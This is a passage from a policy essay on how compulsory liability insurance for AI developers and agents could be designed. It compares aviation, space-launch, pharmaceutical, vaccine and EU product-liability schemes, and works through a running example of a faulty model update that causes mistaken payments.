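The government's share has a justification that doesn't apply to AI. Two treaties make the United States liable for damage its launches cause in other countries, which is partly why Congress created the scheme in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Congress also wanted American companies to be able to compete with foreign ones whose governments offered similar protection.

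Congress still has to provide the federal money, and the government will not pay for harm from a licensee's willful misconduct. The statute, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, covers only licences whose applications are complete by 30 September 2028.

### What could replace weight for an agent

An agent's permissions are probably its closest equivalent to an aircraft's take-off mass. They determine how much money it can move, how many people's records it can read and which systems it can change. Payment limits are the easiest permissions to convert into dollars. If an agent can send up to $1,000 per payment, make up to 20 payments an hour and would run for at most five hours before somebody noticed a fault, it can misdirect at most $100,000.

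Suppose the 2,000 losses from the running example's faulty update were all mistaken payments, and each instance needed a person's approval to send more than $10,000 in total. If the approvals worked, the total loss could not exceed $20 million, compared with $100 million without them.

Access to records is harder to value. An agent that can read a million medical files could do great harm without moving any money, and the number of files would be roughly equivalent to the number of seats in an aircraft. Access to other systems is harder still to value, because one system may hold the passwords to several more.

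Permissions are also much easier to change than an aircraft's weight. A customer could declare low limits to its insurer and raise them the next day. Aviation law avoids the equivalent problem by using the certified maximum mass, even when the aircraft takes off half empty. An AI rule could likewise base the required cover on the highest permissions a customer has registered, and require the software to block anything above them. This would also work for an agent that does several tasks at once, since the required cover would not depend on which task it was doing.

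The proxy should set the minimum cover but not the whole premium. Two airlines flying the same aircraft need the same minimum cover, but an insurer can charge the less careful one more. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurers base their rates on a system's specifications and safeguards, with its performance test scores as another input.

A regulator could also try to calculate a maximum probable loss for a developer, but in the running example the result depends heavily on the chosen threshold. A year's losses have a 1% chance of exceeding about $102 million and a 5% chance of exceeding about $2.4 million. The 5% figure is much lower because the faulty update has only a 2% chance of happening and so has little effect on it.

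The FAA can use a probability threshold of one in ten million because falling debris follows known physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how often an update will make agents misbehave, so for now a regulator can say more about an agent's capabilities than about its likely behavior.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Per-aircraft cover, like ordinary car insurance, assumes that accidents are independent. That assumption was wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX because of a design fault. A bad reading from a single sensor could make its flight control software repeatedly push the nose down. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed less than five months later, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the type, which had nearly 400 aircraft in service. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

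| Loss | Who mainly bore it | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| The two destroyed aircraft | The airlines' insurers | Hull insurance |
| Claims for the deaths | Boeing, its insurers and the airlines' insurers | Product liability and airline liability |
| Airlines' losses from the grounding | Boeing and the airlines | Mostly uninsured |
| Boeing's disrupted production | Boeing | Mostly uninsured |

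By January 2020, Boeing had estimated its costs from the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion, including more than $8 billion in compensation for airlines. Ordinary hull policies did not cover the grounding because the grounded aircraft were undamaged. Manufacturers can buy liability cover for groundings caused by a fault in their aircraft, but its limits are usually far below a loss of this size.

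Per-accident limits worked for the crashes, since the second did not reduce the cover available for the first. But most of the cost came from aircraft that never crashed, and no per-accident limit applied to those. Each airline's insurers covered only one crash, while Boeing's covered both. In the running example, the developer is in Boeing's position but has only $20 million in assets.

The same thing could happen when a developer withdraws a faulty model. If a day's shutdown cost each of the 1,000 customers $10,000, the total would be $10 million, even if the shutdown prevented all further harm to outsiders. Insurance that covered the harm but not the shutdown would give the developer a reason to leave the model running while it looked for a fix. A rule could weaken that incentive by requiring the policy to cover reasonable shutdown costs, or by letting the insurer refuse to reimburse the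 developer for harm after a deliberate delay, while still requiring the insurer to pay the victims.

### When insurers withdrew war cover

Within a week of the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling war and terrorism cover, as the policies allowed. They soon offered third-party war cover again at a higher price, but only up to $50 million a year for each airline. The EU now requires about eight times that for one 737 MAX 8 per accident.

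Many airlines could not have kept flying on that amount, because their leases and other contracts required more. Governments quickly replaced the missing cover. Congress expanded the FAA's power to insure airlines against war risks and capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at the insurance they already had. Britain and other European countries provided cover or guarantees above the new private limit. The European schemes ended in 2002, but the American one lasted until 2014. Separately, property insurers and the World Trade Center's leaseholder argued over whether the attacks there were one event or two.

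Trout and colleagues say that the collapse of terrorism insurance "grounded aviation", and they worry that insurers could abandon AI just as suddenly after a catastrophe. "Nearly grounded" would be more accurate, since governments stepped in before the cancellations could stop most airlines. The comparison is still good, because many airlines lost the same cover in the same week.

The 2004 EU regulation requires cover for war and terrorism, but an operator that cannot buy third-party war cover per accident, as might happen in a market like that of 2001, can buy an annual aggregate instead. The aggregate must be at least the amount in the weight table. For an airline with 100 aircraft the size of the 737 MAX 8, per-accident cover could in theory cost the insurer 30 billion SDRs if every aircraft crashed, whereas the minimum aggregate would cost it 300 million. Under the aggregate, a first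 attack could use up the year's cover and leave nothing for people hurt in a second.

Under the looser American rules, an insurer must normally give the government ten days' notice before cancelling an airline's required cover, but a war exclusion can take effect sooner if the insurer reports it immediately.

An AI insurer that learned of a fault in a widely used model would have a strong reason to cancel quickly. In the running example, a seven-day cancellation clause could leave all 1,000 customers without cover before the developer finished repairing the update. Launch rules prevent sudden cancellation by requiring 30 days' notice and the FAA's express approval before anyone reduces the cover. They also keep the policy in force if the operator stops paying its premium. Insurers would probably charge more to accept these terms for AI, and some might refuse to sell the cover.

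## What medicine and product rules count

Medicines are the closest precedent for insuring AI by the model. A drug company sells one design to thousands or millions of people, and if the design is harmful, it tends to harm them in the same way. German law therefore sets a limit for each medicine. Other schemes count trial participants, doses or sales.

| Scheme | Who pays for it | What the charge depends on | What limits the payout |
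|---|---|---|---|
| German medicines | Drug maker | Probably sales, by class of medicine | A sum per injured person and a total per medicine |
| Dutch clinical trials | The trial's sponsor | Usually the number of participants | A sum per participant, per trial and per year |
| American vaccines | Vaccine maker or importer | Doses, and how many diseases each dose prevents | The money in the fund, with limits on some awards |
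| Swedish medicines | Drug companies that join | Sales | A sum per injured person and a total for a series of injuries |

### The German limit per medicine

Grünenthal sold thalidomide in West Germany from 1957 to 1961 as a sedative called Contergan. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to thousands of children with missing or shortened limbs. In 1970 Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks, which went into a public foundation for the victims. That money ran out in 1997, and the federal government has paid the victims' pensions since.

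The disaster shaped Germany's liability law for medicines, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Product Risks Today* (2026). The current system dates from a 1976 act. Under section 84 of the Federal Ministry of Health's *Medicinal Products Act* (2005), the company that puts a medicine on the German market must pay compensation if the medicine kills or substantially injures someone, without proof of fault. The injured person has to show that the medicine, used as intended, does more harm than is tolerable given current medical knowledge, or that its label or instructions were out of date. If the medicine could have caused the injury, the court presumes that it did, unless there is another possible cause. Another medicine does not count as such a cause.

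Section 94 requires the company to prove that it can pay, through an insurance policy or a bank guarantee. Section 88 sets the amounts:

- €600,000 for each person killed or injured, or €36,000 a year
- €120 million for everyone harmed by the same medicine, or €7.2 million a year

These figures limit both the company's liability under the act and the cover it must hold. A company with the required cover can therefore always pay what it owes under the act, and victims bear any losses above the limits. They can still sue under ordinary negligence law, which has no such limits, but the act doesn't require cover for those claims.

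If the claims for one medicine exceed €120 million, the act cuts every award in the same proportion:

payment = (the person's loss, up to €600,000) × (€120 million ÷ the sum of all losses, each counted up to €600,000)

Suppose a medicine leaves 300 people with losses of €1 million each and another 400 with losses of €150,000 each, a total of €360 million. The limit per person reduces the first group's claims to €600,000 each, or €180 million. The second group's €60 million brings the total to €240 million. That is twice the limit for the medicine, so everyone's award is halved. People in the second group receive €75,000 each, half of what they lost. People in the first group receive €300,000 each, only 30% of what they lost, because both limits reduce their awards.

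Injuries from a medicine can take years to appear, so an insurer may have to start paying before it knows the total. The act adopts Germany's general rules on compulsory insurance, which deal with part of this problem. When a policy is too small for all the claims, injured people with no other source of compensation are paid before health insurers seeking reimbursement. Once the money has run out, the insurer may pay nothing to a late claimant it had no reason to expect.

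The limit weakens the maker's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If more testing cut the chance of the €360 million disaster from 2% to 1%, it would prevent €3.6 million of expected harm but reduce the maker's expected liability under the act by only €1.2 million. An insured maker saves even less unless its premium depends on the testing. Drug makers test anyway, largely because they cannot sell a medicine without a licence. Most AI developers need no such licence, so an AI rule that copied the German limit would rely more on the premium to encourage testing.

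Like California's requirement for driverless fleets, the €120 million stays the same whether a medicine has 1,000 patients or 10 million. In the running example, a limit of $120 million per model would fully compensate all 2,000 victims of the faulty update, provided the rule covered financial losses, which the German act does not. If the update had affected ten instances at each customer instead of two, losses would have reached $500 million, and each victim would have received $12,000 of the $50,000 they had lost.

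### How insurers provide the cover

The German insurers' association, GDV, publishes a model policy for pharmaceutical companies' product liability, which its members may use or change. The model policy, *Besondere Bedingungen und Risikobeschreibungen für die Versicherung der Produkt-Haftpflicht (Inland) pharmazeutischer Unternehmer* (2007), treats all injuries from the same medicine and the same cause as one loss event, dated to the first injury. The policy in force on that date pays for the whole series, including injuries that happen years later.

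Under the model policy's wording, the limit applies to each medicine, which is a wider unit than the loss event. If a company sells a contaminated batch of a medicine and later discovers an unrelated side effect, it has two loss events, but a single sum for that medicine has to cover both. Payments under similar policies for the same medicine also count against that sum.

The model policy does not pay for withdrawing a medicine or changing its packaging, so the company bears those costs, as Boeing and the airlines bore most of the cost of grounding the 737 MAX. The policy does discourage the company from continuing to sell a medicine after the authorities have ordered it to stop, because the insurer pays the people harmed by those sales and can then recover the full amount from the company.

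Although the limit attaches to the medicine, the premium seems to depend on sales. In a questionnaire, the German insurance provider degenia (2024) asks drug companies for their turnover in Germany from prescription medicines, pharmacy-only medicines, and medicines that any shop may sell. An AI insurer could likewise attach the limit to the model and charge by revenue, with a higher rate for models whose agents can move money. Revenue is easy to audit, but halving prices would also halve a developer's premium without reducing the risk.

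Few insurers would want to promise €120 million for every medicine a client sells. Munich Re's *Information about data protection for the Pharmapool* describes how German insurers share this risk through a pool of insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). A drug company usually buys its policy from an ordinary insurer, and the pool takes on part of that insurer's risk. Munich Re manages the pool and processes its claims data, partly for statistics. This gives the members a broader record of claims than any one of them would have alone.

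If one member cannot pay, the others must take over its share, according to Hannover Re's *Long-term commitments*. If the pool owed the full €120 million, a member with a 5% share would pay €6 million, or about €6.7 million if a member with a 10% share could not pay. A pool for AI losses could spread a $100 million claim in the same way, although all its members would be exposed to the same few models.

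### Counting trial participants

German law also requires insurance for clinical trials, as the insurance broker Funk notes. The insurance must pay even if nobody is liable and provide at least €500,000 for each participant who dies or becomes permanently unable to work.

The Netherlands' 2015 rules apply limits to three units at once, requiring cover of at least €650,000 per participant, €5 million per trial and €7.5 million a year for all of a sponsor's trials. Eight losses of €650,000 in one trial would total €5.2 million, slightly more than the minimum for the trial.

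Insurers usually charge more for a trial with more participants, so a sponsor saves money by exposing fewer people. But the price may not reflect how the sponsor exposes them, such as how much time it leaves between doses. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart, and all six suffered multiple organ failure. The sponsor, TeGenero, reportedly had £2 million of insurance and became insolvent within months. If the researchers had waited a day after the first man's dose, they would probably have harmed only him. European guidance the next year recommended leaving time between the first participants' doses in such trials.

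An AI developer can do the same by releasing an update to a few customers first. In the running example, if a fault appeared at the first ten customers and the developer stopped the release in time, it would cause 20 losses totaling $1 million instead of $100 million. An insurer could reward this by basing the premium on the largest number of customers that receive an untested update at once. The German limit per medicine gives makers no such incentive, because the required cover is the same however they release the product.

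### A levy on each dose

In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by certain vaccines. The money comes from a fund supplied by a tax on each dose. People must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer, and the program doesn't require them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. It caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000.

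The original tax varied with the expected injuries from each kind of vaccine. A dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough carried a tax of $4.56, while a polio dose carried 29 cents. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Under the flat rate, a maker paid 75 cents in tax on a dose of flu vaccine and $2.25 on a dose of the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

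Neither version does much to reward a careful manufacturer. The original rates were lower for safer kinds of vaccine, but two companies making the same kind paid the same tax even if one company's vaccine caused fewer injuries. The flat rate removed the incentive to make safer kinds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that people cannot sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design, so the pressure to improve designs comes mostly from regulators and competitors.

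The levy raises more money as more people are exposed, whereas the German limit does not increase. The fund has no total limit for each vaccine, but it can pay only what it holds. If it ran short, it would pay awards in full in the order they became final, until the money ran out. In the German example, some victims would then get everything they were owed and others would get nothing until more tax came in, whereas the proportional cut gives everybody half.

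### Sharing the cost by sales

Sweden's pharmaceutical insurance began in 1978 as a voluntary scheme, and its member companies sell nearly all the medicines in the country. An injured patient applies to the scheme and needs to show only that a medicine probably caused the injury and that the injury was worse than the patient should have had to accept given the illness.

Members contribute according to their sales. A company with 5% of sales would pay about 5% of the cost of all injuries, whether its own medicines or another member's caused them. If its better testing prevented SEK 100 million of injuries, the company would save about SEK 5 million and its competitors would save the rest. Of the schemes compared here, this one and the flat vaccine tax reward care the least, although both spare victims a long argument about fault.

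The Swedish scheme also has a limit for a series of injuries with a common cause. After Sweden vaccinated most of its population against swine flu in 2009 and 2010, several hundred people, many of them children, developed narcolepsy. In 2016 parliament promised that the state would cover compensation above the scheme's limits, up to SEK 10 million per person. Taxpayers also ended up paying for the thalidomide fund, so a legislature that sets a total limit per AI model should probably decide in advance whether the state will pay claims above it.

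### The European cap on identical products

For other products, European law used to let each country set a similar cap. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Most member states had no tradition of limiting such liability, but Article 16 let a country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from "identical items with the same defect". The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, which the euro later replaced one for one. Germany set its cap at €85 million, and Spain and Portugal also adopted caps.

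This wording differs from that of the Medicinal Products Act, and the difference affects how much victims can recover. Suppose a kettle has a wiring fault that causes €100 million of injuries and a separate lid fault that causes €60 million. Germany's €85 million cap applies to each defect, so the producer owes €85 million for the wiring and €60 million for the lid. If the cap applied to the product, as the limit for a medicine does, the producer would owe €85 million in total.

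The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It includes software in the definition of a product and drops the optional cap. Article 15 prevents contracts and national law from limiting a producer's liability to an injured person. The Bundestag passed Germany's version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German version covers apps and AI systems.

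Germany keeps its liability limits for medicines, because the directive does not affect special liability systems that a country already had in July 1985. Germany will therefore cap strict liability for medicines but not for AI models.

Removing the cap matters only for producers that can pay more than the cap. The developer in the running example has only $20 million, so it could not have paid €85 million. The directive does not require producers to carry insurance. It allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent producers, and it asks the European Commission to report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available.

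Many losses from AI agents also fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes or property used only for those purposes. A person could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company could not claim if an agent deleted its customer records. Someone whose savings an agent sent to the wrong account probably could not claim either.

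The two German systems also treat unforeseeable faults differently. A software producer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a drug maker cannot. GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* argues that this defence helps to keep the stricter new product liability insurable. Insurers benefit from narrower liability, so one would expect them to argue this. They do cover unforeseeable effects of medicines, but with a fixed limit and a pool to share the cost. A law that denied AI developers the defence and required them to buy insurance might need similar arrangements.

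### A model that changes every month

A limit per product works only if people can tell one product from the next. For medicines, the licence largely settles this. A German drug maker needs a new authorisation to change a medicine's active ingredient or its amount. Patients who take the medicine ten years apart therefore take essentially the same thing, so insurers can use old claims to estimate future ones.

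A developer may update a model every month and keep the same name. In one respect, each update is closer to a new drug formula than to a new batch, because the developer ships it to change what the model does. The Medicinal Products Act defines a batch as the quantity made from the same starting material in one production process, and drug makers try to make every batch identical.

Whether an updated version counts as the same model affects how much victims receive. Suppose the developer in the running example ships two faulty updates, in January and July, each causing $100 million of losses, and the law sets a limit of $120 million per model. If both versions count as the same model, the 4,000 victims share $120 million and each receives $30,000. If they count as different models, each victim receives the full $50,000. But an insurer of twelve monthly versions might then have to cover up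 to $1.44 billion, and a developer might delay a needed safety fix because it would require a new policy.

Ordinary policy wording may not resolve this either. GDV's model policy for medicines covers an increase or extension of the risks it lists but excludes new risks that arise after the policy begins. If an update let a model make payments for the first time, the developer would call that an extension, but the insurer might call it a new risk.

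The 2024 directive avoids much of this difficulty. A producer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A victim therefore does not have to show that the January and July versions are the same product.

The distinction still matters for deadlines, because a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period in which people can claim. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions:

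1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

A developer could keep many updates below this threshold by describing them broadly in its first risk assessment. The threshold would therefore be a poor test for an insurance limit, since the developer's wording could affect how much cover it needed. For medicines, the regulator decides whether a change needs a new authorisation.

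The same test can move responsibility to a customer. If a business downloads a model, substantially modifies it outside the developer's control and then puts it into service, the directive treats the business as a manufacturer. If the modified version then injures people, the only insurance in place could be a policy that the original developer bought for a different product, or there could be none.

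## One policy per model or per developer

German law requires the company that sells a medicine to carry insurance for it, regardless of who prescribes or takes it. An AI law could likewise require each developer to insure each of its models separately or to hold one policy for everything it does. Customers would then not need their own insurance against faults in the models.

### The case for insuring the source

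A faulty update comes from the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in support of a model product liability bill that developers have exclusive control over a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. It says the businesses that deploy the model can do little to test or fix it. This is slightly overstated, since a customer can try the model on its own work and refuse to give it risky permissions. But a customer that finds a fault can only report it or stop using the model, while the developer can usually correct it for everyone.

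Insuring the source also requires few policies. In the running example, an insurer that collected $4 million from the developer could spend $400,000 examining how the developer tests updates. An insurer that collected $4,000 from each customer would spend half of that premium on a single $2,000 inspection. A regulator would have one certificate to check, and would know in advance how much money victims could draw on if the model failed.

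Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to make their clients safer outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Like Shavell, Trout sees less to gain when the victims are a company's own buyers, and the most to gain when catastrophes harm outsiders. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate for a few major developers, covering catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

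Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they cover. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so victims get little that they could not have claimed from the owner, and nobody outside the company has a reason to inspect it.

But having few policies makes the insurer's net income much less predictable. Suppose a mutual insures five developers, each with an independent 2% chance a year of a $100 million loss. It would collect $10 million a year in pure premiums. In about nine years out of ten it would pay nothing, and in the other it would owe at least $100 million. A car insurer with 10,000 policies has claims that vary much less from year to year relative to its premiums, so a mutual for developers would need far more capital for each dollar of premium.

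### What a $25 million policy does

Suppose the law requires the developer in the running example to hold a policy with a $25 million annual aggregate. In an ordinary year, the policy pays all $2 million of claims. In a year with a faulty update, losses reach $102 million and the policy pays about a quarter of them. If the victims share the money in proportion to their losses, one who lost $50,000 receives about $12,250. The developer's own $20 million could raise the total to $45 million, but paying it would leave the developer with nothing.

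The insurer expects to pay 0.98 × $2 million + 0.02 × $25 million, or $2.46 million a year. That is $1.54 million less than the expected harm, so even a premium that exactly matched the insurer's expected payout would make the model look safer to the developer than it is.

Halving the chance of a faulty update prevents $1 million of expected harm. The table shows how cover changes the amount the developer saves each year by doing this.

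| Developer's cover | Saving on premium | Saving on its own expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $25 million, same price whatever the testing | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $25 million, price reflects the testing | $230,000 | $200,000 | $430,000 |
| $82 million, price reflects the testing | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |

The developer has the full incentive to test only when the limit and its own assets together cover the largest loss. A higher limit would keep the total saving from testing at $1 million, but more of the saving would come from a lower premium, so more would depend on the insurer judging the testing correctly. If the limit were $102 million and the insurer never looked at the testing, the developer would save nothing by testing.

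An $82 million limit is well above $50 million, the top of the specialist range. The developer could perhaps combine policies from several insurers, as OpenAI presumably did to reach its reported $300 million.

### What counts as one model

If the law attaches the $25 million to each model, it has to define a model. Monthly updates make that difficult, and so do the many versions of a single system. A developer may train one large system and turn it into a chat assistant, a coding agent and a smaller, cheaper version. Its customers may fine-tune their copies, training them further on their own data. If the developer releases the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy and modify the model.

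One option is to count pretrained systems. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as writing code and solving problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw system predicts text, does not depend on this second stage. Figures from Kaplan's article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, show how much the second stage matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. These results suggest that a rule counting pretrained systems could put a simple chatbot and a much more capable agent under the same limit, although similar losses don't prove that two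 models grew out of the same pretrained system.

California's 2025 transparency law for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, counts computing power instead. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base system and another 10²⁵ on each of three variants. Each variant has used 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, but if the three count as a single model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Someone has to decide what counts as one model before adding up the operations, so the threshold cannot settle that question.

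An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated some fine-tuned copies as separate models. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee says that from 2027 the bill would have covered any copy of a covered model whose fine-tuning used more computing power than a threshold set by a state agency. The bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly, to include giving a model access to tools or data and combining it with other software. If an insurance rule treated every such modification as a new model, the running example would have 1,000 models, because each customer connects the developer's model to its own systems. A limit per model would then in practice be a limit per customer.

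Two systems should probably share an insurance limit if one fault could affect both. A statute could define a model family as all the systems a developer builds from the same pretrained weights, including copies that customers fine-tune on the developer's servers, and apply one limit to the family. This definition would miss some shared faults, such as bad training data that a developer used in two unrelated systems. But it would be easier to check than one based on capability, because the developer knows which weights it started from.

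### Registering four variants

Suppose the developer in the running example registers its model as four variants, and the law requires a separate $25 million policy for each. The developer changes nothing else, so losses in a year with a faulty update still total $102 million. How much the policies pay depends on how the losses are divided among the variants. In the last two rows of the table, each variant's ordinary claims are proportional to its share of use.

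| Registration | Where the faulty update's losses fall | Total limits | Amount paid | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | On the one model | $25 million | $25 million | 25% |
| Four variants, equal use | All on one variant | $100 million | $26.5 million | 26% |
| Four variants, one with 80% of use | On all four, in proportion to use | $100 million | $45.4 million | 45% |
| Four variants, equal use | Equally on all four | $100 million | $100 million | 98% |

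Total cover quadruples in all three cases with four variants, but victims gain almost nothing if only one variant is faulty. The other three policies still have most of their $75 million left, but those victims can't claim any of it.

The developer would usually prefer to register one model. If a fault would affect all four variants equally, separate policies would raise the developer's annual pure premium from $2.46 million to $3.96 million, so it could save $1.5 million a year by describing the variants as four settings of one product. If the law exempted models with few users, the developer might instead register enough separate variants to keep each below the user threshold.

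### Insuring the developer instead

Policies could avoid this problem by covering developers rather than particular models, as Weil (2026) proposed in July in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, was also first author of the 2024 paper that compared AI cover to compulsory car insurance.

Under this proposal, a policy would last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole, as most commercial liability policies do. The premium would change as the operations changed. Weil compares this to workers' compensation insurance, which employers buy to cover injuries to their staff. The insurer sets the premium from estimated payroll and corrects it at year's end. If the developer in the running example expected 1,000 customers but averaged 1,500, it would owe roughly $1 million more in premium for ordinary errors.

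Some changes would make the insurer reassess the developer without waiting for the year to end:

- a new frontier training run
- the release of a model's weights, when customers could previously reach it only through the developer's servers
- capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated

Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy, and the insurer would monitor them. The limit would then not depend on how many variants the developer released.

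The three triggers still need definitions, but mistakes about them would do less damage. If a developer and its insurer disagreed over whether an update added new capabilities, they would be arguing about the premium, and victims would still have a policy to claim on. To ensure this, the statute would have to require the insurer to pay victims even when the developer had failed to report a change. The insurer could then recover the money from the developer, as British motor insurers can from an owner who ignores a safety-critical update.

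The triggers could all miss the faulty update in the running example, because a bug that sends payments to the wrong accounts adds no capability and can arrive in a routine release. The insurer's only protection would be its monitoring, so the policy should probably require the developer to report every release and send new versions to a few customers first.

A single limit for the whole developer can also become too small as the developer grows, just as California's $5 million limit for driverless fleets can as a fleet grows. Weil would have the government set different minimums for "different circumstances", which would allow a scale based on revenue or use.

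Weil presents insurance as an alternative to private auditing. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil argues that auditors chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. Developers would choose their insurers too, but an insurer that charged too little to win business would lose money on claims.

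Weil acknowledges that this argument is weakest for the worst catastrophes. An insurer that cannot pay for a catastrophe is itself judgment-proof, so it has no more at stake than an auditor. Weil would therefore limit the mandate to losses that private capital can cover, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. For larger losses, Weil suggests public backstops, a duty on all frontier developers to share the cost, and punitive damages after near misses. Trout emphasizes catastrophic cover more, but a mutual could also pay only up to a limit.

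Weil adds that precautions that reduce insurable losses largely also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The article's example is a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed. The argument is convincing for containment and monitoring, but less so for precautions against many everyday insurance claims, since checking that an agent pays the right supplier does not stop somebody from using a model to design a weapon.

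### Who is covered, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), also from July, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. It does not require insurance, so a developer with too few assets could owe a large judgment and pay little of it. But its choices about what to count would also matter in an insurance rule.

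The bill sets four thresholds for catastrophic harm: 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The faulty update in the running example meets none of them. The California transparency law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

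Deaths and injuries count toward the bill's thresholds if they come from a single event or from one or more of a developer's models over any 12 months. If each of four variants caused 30 deaths in a year, the total would be 120 and the developer would be liable, regardless of how it had registered them. The property damage clause also totals losses over 12 months, but it does not mention "one or more AI models". If each variant caused $300 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single model had passed $1 billion. An insurance rule that uses annual totals should state in every clause which models' losses it adds together.

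For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, so a lawsuit could begin more than ten years after the release.

Weil's annual policies would not automatically cover that period. Suppose a developer releases weights in 2027 and closes in 2029, and somebody uses a modified copy to cause a catastrophe in 2031. The harm falls within the five years, but the company and its policy may no longer exist. An insurance rule could require the developer to buy all five years of cover before the release. Insurers would find this hard to price because the developer cannot count the copies, see what people do with them, or withdraw them if something goes wrong.

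The bill also uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, bracketed so that each state can change it. In the full text, the threshold helps define the developer. A company that has done a training run above it is liable for any of its general-purpose models that could cause catastrophic harm, including those trained with less computing. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, instead applies the threshold to each model.

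This difference now matters a great deal. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes training after pretraining. The summary's version of the threshold and the California definition would therefore both exclude most of that year's Claude models. The full text would cover every sufficiently dangerous Claude model if Anthropic had exceeded the threshold even once. A commenter on the post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded it.

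Applying the threshold to the developer is better, but it still misses a new company that builds a dangerous model with less computing power. It also misses more companies every year as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability. If that amount fell to a third, a model that once took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations would take 8 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. A legislature that uses such a threshold should let a regulator lower it.

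For mistaken payments, computing power matters much less than an agent's permissions. Computing power makes more sense as one factor in the premium. Weil would use it this way, together with safety evaluations and the scale of deployment.

### Developers with more money than their insurers

The developer in the running example has $20 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. A $25 million policy would equal about 0.02% of that. Anthropic could pay for all the losses in the example's faulty-update year out of its own funds, so such a policy would do little for victims or for Anthropic's incentives.

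According to Sellers' report on the filing, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that losses could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The filing also says that insurers may lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). The warning is consistent with the policy limits that insurers currently offer, although companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

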